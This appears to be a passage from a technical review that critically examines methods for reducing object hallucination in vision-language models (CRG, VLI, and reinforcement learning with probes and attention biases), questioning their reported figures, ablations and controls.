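Compared with Yin and colleagues' baseline, CRG's gain would be about 1 to 3 points instead of 5 to 7, and the sham repair comes within about a point of it. Cheng and colleagues say they used greedy decoding unless otherwise specified, but their baseline is low enough that they may have used sampling, which lowered the same model's score by about 6 points in Yin and colleagues' adversarial test on the other image collection. Different prompts could also explain the gap.

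Some of the published scores are inconsistent. Cheng and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.4% and an F1 of 86.5% for LLaVA on the popular split, but if half of the questions are about present objects, that accuracy implies an F1 of at least 86.9%. Their scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B have the same problem on two splits.

Their ablations also cast doubt on the explanation. Averaged over the three POPE splits, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 87.7% with the full method. It reached 87.5% when CRG changed only the heads whose text part favoured "yes", and 87.3% when it changed only those whose text part favoured "no". These two changes push answers in opposite directions, so if they corrected different errors, their gains should roughly add up. Instead, each produced nearly the whole gain. A baseline that was low for some other reason would explain this pattern better.

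The captions show a similar pattern. Changing only the heads where the text opposed the chosen word cut the share of captions with an invented object to 35.2%, almost as low as with the full method. This is odd because weakening the opposition to a word the model has already chosen should rarely make it choose another.

A useful control would weaken the text part of the same number of randomly chosen heads. The main ablations instead vary the type of conflict, the layers, the number of heads and the strength of the change. Cheng and colleagues also chose the number of heads separately for each POPE split, which a developer couldn't do for ordinary questions.

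### Steering towards part of the image

In *Vision-Language Introspection*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also fault models for relying on language priors over visual evidence. Their method, VLI, compares next-word probabilities with and without the image, and intervenes when they differ by more than a set amount. It picks the word whose probability the image raises most and uses selected attention heads to find the image region responsible. An inpainting model then makes two edited images, one that keeps only this region and one that keeps only the rest.

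The model processes both pictures, and VLI adds part of the difference between their internal states to the original state at every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{region}} - h_{\text{rest}})$$

Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions whose answers are judged by GPT-4, the share of hallucinated answers fell from 58.3% to 45.6% for LLaVA-1.5 (about twelve fewer answers) and from 40.6% to 34.4% for Qwen3-VL (about six fewer).

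With VLI, average accuracy on POPE's COCO questions rose from 83.8% to 89.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 91.1% to 92.6% for Qwen3-VL. LLaVA's recall stayed near 86%, while the share of questions about absent objects that it answered "yes" fell from roughly 18% to 7%. Qwen3-VL's recall rose by about three points without more false "yes" answers. The recall and false "yes" rates are estimates from the average accuracy and F1. VLI therefore seems to do more than change how often the models say "yes".

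However, the condition that triggers VLI doesn't fit the explanation. If a language prior for red apples outweighs a picture of a green one, the model will favour "red" with or without the image. The two sets of probabilities will be nearly identical, so VLI won't intervene. If the picture makes the model switch from "red" to "green", the probabilities will differ a lot, and VLI will treat the difference as a sign of hallucination. VLI may still help by strengthening the effect of the region that the model attends to, but that wouldn't show that language priors caused the errors.

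The ablations suggest that both edited pictures contribute. LLaVA's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 53.4% without the picture that keeps only the region, and 50.3% without the other. The main experiments don't include steering towards a random region of the same size, so it's unclear how much the choice of region matters.

Another ablation suggests how noisy these results are. VLI's last step divides all the word scores by the same number to make the model less confident. This can't change which word scores highest, so it shouldn't affect greedy decoding, which the paper uses by default. Yet removing the step raised the hallucination rate by 1.5 points. Variation in GPT-4's judgements or some other difference between the runs may be responsible.

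Liu and colleagues also found that repairs developed for older models can harm newer ones. All six competing methods they tested raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the COCO questions, but four lowered Qwen3-VL's, one by 6 points. Poor tuning for the newer model may explain part of the decline.

### What changes when the model is trained?

Developers can also repair a model by training it further. According to Shu and colleagues, methods that improve the training scheme often treat misalignment as a data problem or a general gap between images and text. Some train the model to represent matching images and captions more similarly, and others fine-tune it on generated instructions or ranked answers. When such broad changes improve a model, researchers learn little about where the errors began unless they also look inside it.

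*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* examines reinforcement learning. Its main model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, learned to cross a frozen lake with holes, make a sum with cards, push boxes to targets and find objects in simulated rooms. It was rewarded mainly for success at these tasks. During training, the model also got better at separate questions about single images, such as how many holes there were, improving by up to about 11 points. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations of the same tasks did not produce this improvement.

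The researchers trained probes to answer these questions from the model's internal vectors. In the lake task, probe accuracy stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% on the encoder's output but rose from 80.6% to 91.7% at layer 17 of the language model. In the box task, accuracy stayed between 20.7% and 23.6% on the encoder's output but rose from 47.9% to 63.6% at layer 17. The paper concludes that training improved how the language model uses visual information but did not consistently improve what the probes could read from the encoder.

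The flat encoder results are weaker evidence than they appear. The paper doesn't say whether the encoder's weights could change during reinforcement learning. If they were frozen, the results had to be flat. The encoder probe also misses a lot of information. In the box task, it never did better than 24%, although a probe in the language model reached 48% before training began. The language model gets the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained more than the probe could read. The probe might therefore have missed an improvement in the encoder.

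Training also slightly changed how the model distributed its attention. The average visual token received 0.340 times as much attention as the average token before training and 0.358 times as much afterwards. For text tokens, the figure fell from 2.70 to 2.66. To test whether this matters, the researchers took the untrained model and added a fixed bias to its attention scores before softmax. They tried this on visual or text tokens, and in the earlier or later half of the language model's layers:

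| Change to the untrained model | Count holes | Read cards | Count boxes | Name objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 82.2% | 25.0% | 78.8% |
| More attention to image, later layers | 33.9% | 83.3% | 27.9% | 80.5% |
| More attention to image, earlier layers | 31.7% | 81.7% | 26.4% | 79.0% |
| More attention to text, later layers | 23.3% | 77.8% | 24.3% | 78.8% |

This is the right kind of control. The change worked best where the explanation implied it would, and because these aren't yes-or-no questions, a shift towards answering "yes" can't explain the gain. The differences are small, though. If the researchers tested on only the held-out fifth of each dataset for the first three tasks, the best version correctly answered nine more of the 180 questions about holes, two more of the 180 about cards and four more of the 140 about boxes.

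Results from Qwen3-VL-4B suggest that at least some of its original errors in counting holes were utilisation failures, in which the model had visual evidence but didn't use it. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 42.2% to 51.9%. Learning only the attention bias, with the original weights unchanged, raised it to 53.3%. The bias had the advantage of being learned from labelled examples of the same question, but it couldn't add visual information that the encoder had missed.

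It's less clear that greater attention to the image explains the gains from reinforcement learning. Training raised the ratio of image to text attention by only about 7%. A bias of about 0.07 at every layer would raise it by roughly the same amount, but the smallest non-zero bias the researchers tried was 0.25, which raises the ratio by 28%. In the box task, learning the bias raised the image's attention figure from 0.411 to 0.632, an increase about twelve times as large as the one from reinforcement learning.

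Reinforcement learning may instead have redirected attention to more useful parts of the image, or changed how later layers process their input. A more direct test would lower the trained model's attention to the image to its original level. If most of the improvement remained, the small increase in attention couldn't be the main cause.
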